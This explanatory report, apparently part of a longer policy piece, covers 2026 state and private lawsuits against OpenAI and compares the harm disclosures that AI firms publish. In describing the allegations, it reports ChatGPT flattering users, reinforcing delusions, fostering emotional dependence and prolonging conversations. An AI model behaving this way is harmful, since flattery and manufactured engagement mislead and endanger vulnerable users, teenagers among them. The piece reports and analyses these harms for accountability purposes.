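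In September, Florida asked the court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state. It also wanted OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). None of the requested orders would require OpenAI to count or report psychological harm. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

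Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) noted in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the states had not waited for federal AI rules. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence and reinforce delusions, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. They want penalties and changes to ChatGPT. Geo News reported that they also want the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed.

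OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving its safeguards, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. He also asked for industry-wide rules. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reported that all the allegations might predate ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August. If they do, the timing would affect what a court orders OpenAI to change much more than whether it pays for past harm.

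### What the filings reveal about OpenAI's knowledge

These are all allegations, and the evidence of what OpenAI knew is weaker than the complaints' language suggests. Florida cites no internal documents about the spring 2025 updates. It relies mostly on news articles, research and OpenAI's public statements, and makes its other claims "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not know them directly.

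Florida's most specific claim about testing concerns the original GPT-4o. The state alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety tests to one week to launch a day before Google, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. The alleged events date from spring 2024, about a year before HH. If true, they are evidence of how the company treated safety staff, but they can't show what anyone knew about the later updates. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes a similar claim and supports it with a public post by Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI and warned when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

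The complaint in another private suit, published by Reason (2026), alleges that OpenAI's safety systems deactivated the account of a man who was stalking the plaintiff, and that employees then restored it. The man was arrested in January 2026 and charged with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. OpenAI's records should show who restored the account and what they had read. In response to the suit, the company said it had continued to improve how ChatGPT handles distress, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

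The filings add little so far about spring 2025, but lawsuits could reveal more through *discovery*, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. The most useful documents would be the Slack messages about HH's sycophancy, the record of who approved its release, and any replies from the deputies Altman forwarded the March emails to.

### What companies publish voluntarily

OpenAI's post of 2 May 2025 and its October 2025 estimates of distress among users disclosed more than any law required. Its first report on teenagers' use, in October 2026, is less informative. OpenAI said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. But an average can hide the few heavy users who matter most. If 99 percent of teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and 1 percent for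 eight hours, the average would be 14.7 minutes. With about 100 million users under 18, that 1 percent would be a million people. The nine-in-ten figure doesn't rule out other uses, since a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it.

Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media questioned whether OpenAI knows which users are teenagers, since her organization's tests found that ChatGPT often failed to identify them. She also pointed out that ChatGPT can do a student's homework in seconds, so 15 minutes of use may have a large effect. OpenAI could answer some of these doubts by publishing how long the heaviest 1 percent of teenage users spend on ChatGPT and how many of them show signs of distress.

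Anthropic has published a detailed account of its three bugs and, in *Who's in Charge?*, rates of potentially harmful conversations. Readers can't tell which chatbot is safer by comparing Anthropic's rate of 0.076 percent for severe potential to distort beliefs with OpenAI's 0.07 percent for signs of psychosis or mania, because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of users. Researchers at Google and Microsoft have published methods for finding harms, but the studies described earlier give no rates for Gemini or Copilot.

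### How liability affects monitoring

The threat of a lawsuit can encourage a company to look for harm. Ignorance is not a complete defence, because plaintiffs can often argue that the company should have known about a danger. Finding a fault early also leaves fewer people to compensate.

But a company that investigates also creates evidence against itself. In its first post about HH, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida and Lines's lawyers quote this as an admission, and the attorneys general cited the longer post in their letter. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, which should protect the rollback. Courts disagree about whether this rule also protects a company's analysis of what went wrong.

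In a hypothetical case, a fault will cost a company $100 million in damages if it never investigates, $150 million if its records show that it knew and did nothing, and $20 million if it finds and fixes the fault early. Investigating is worthwhile as long as the search and the fix together cost less than $80 million. But if staff expect executives to reject any fix that reduces daily use, not investigating is cheaper, because finding the fault and leaving it in place would raise the damages to $150 million.

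Some laws give companies a further reason not to look for harms, because the legal duties depend on what the company knows. SB 243's special protections for minors apply only to a user the operator "knows is a minor", and the reporting deadline in SB 53 starts when the developer discovers an incident. Requiring companies to measure certain harms every few months, and to have an outside auditor check the method, would stop them from choosing not to look for those harms.

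Legislators could also protect companies that report early. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them. A similar rule for AI companies should protect only the report. If it also protected the company from claims over the harm itself, families such as the Raines couldn't sue, and the company would have much less financial reason to fix the model.
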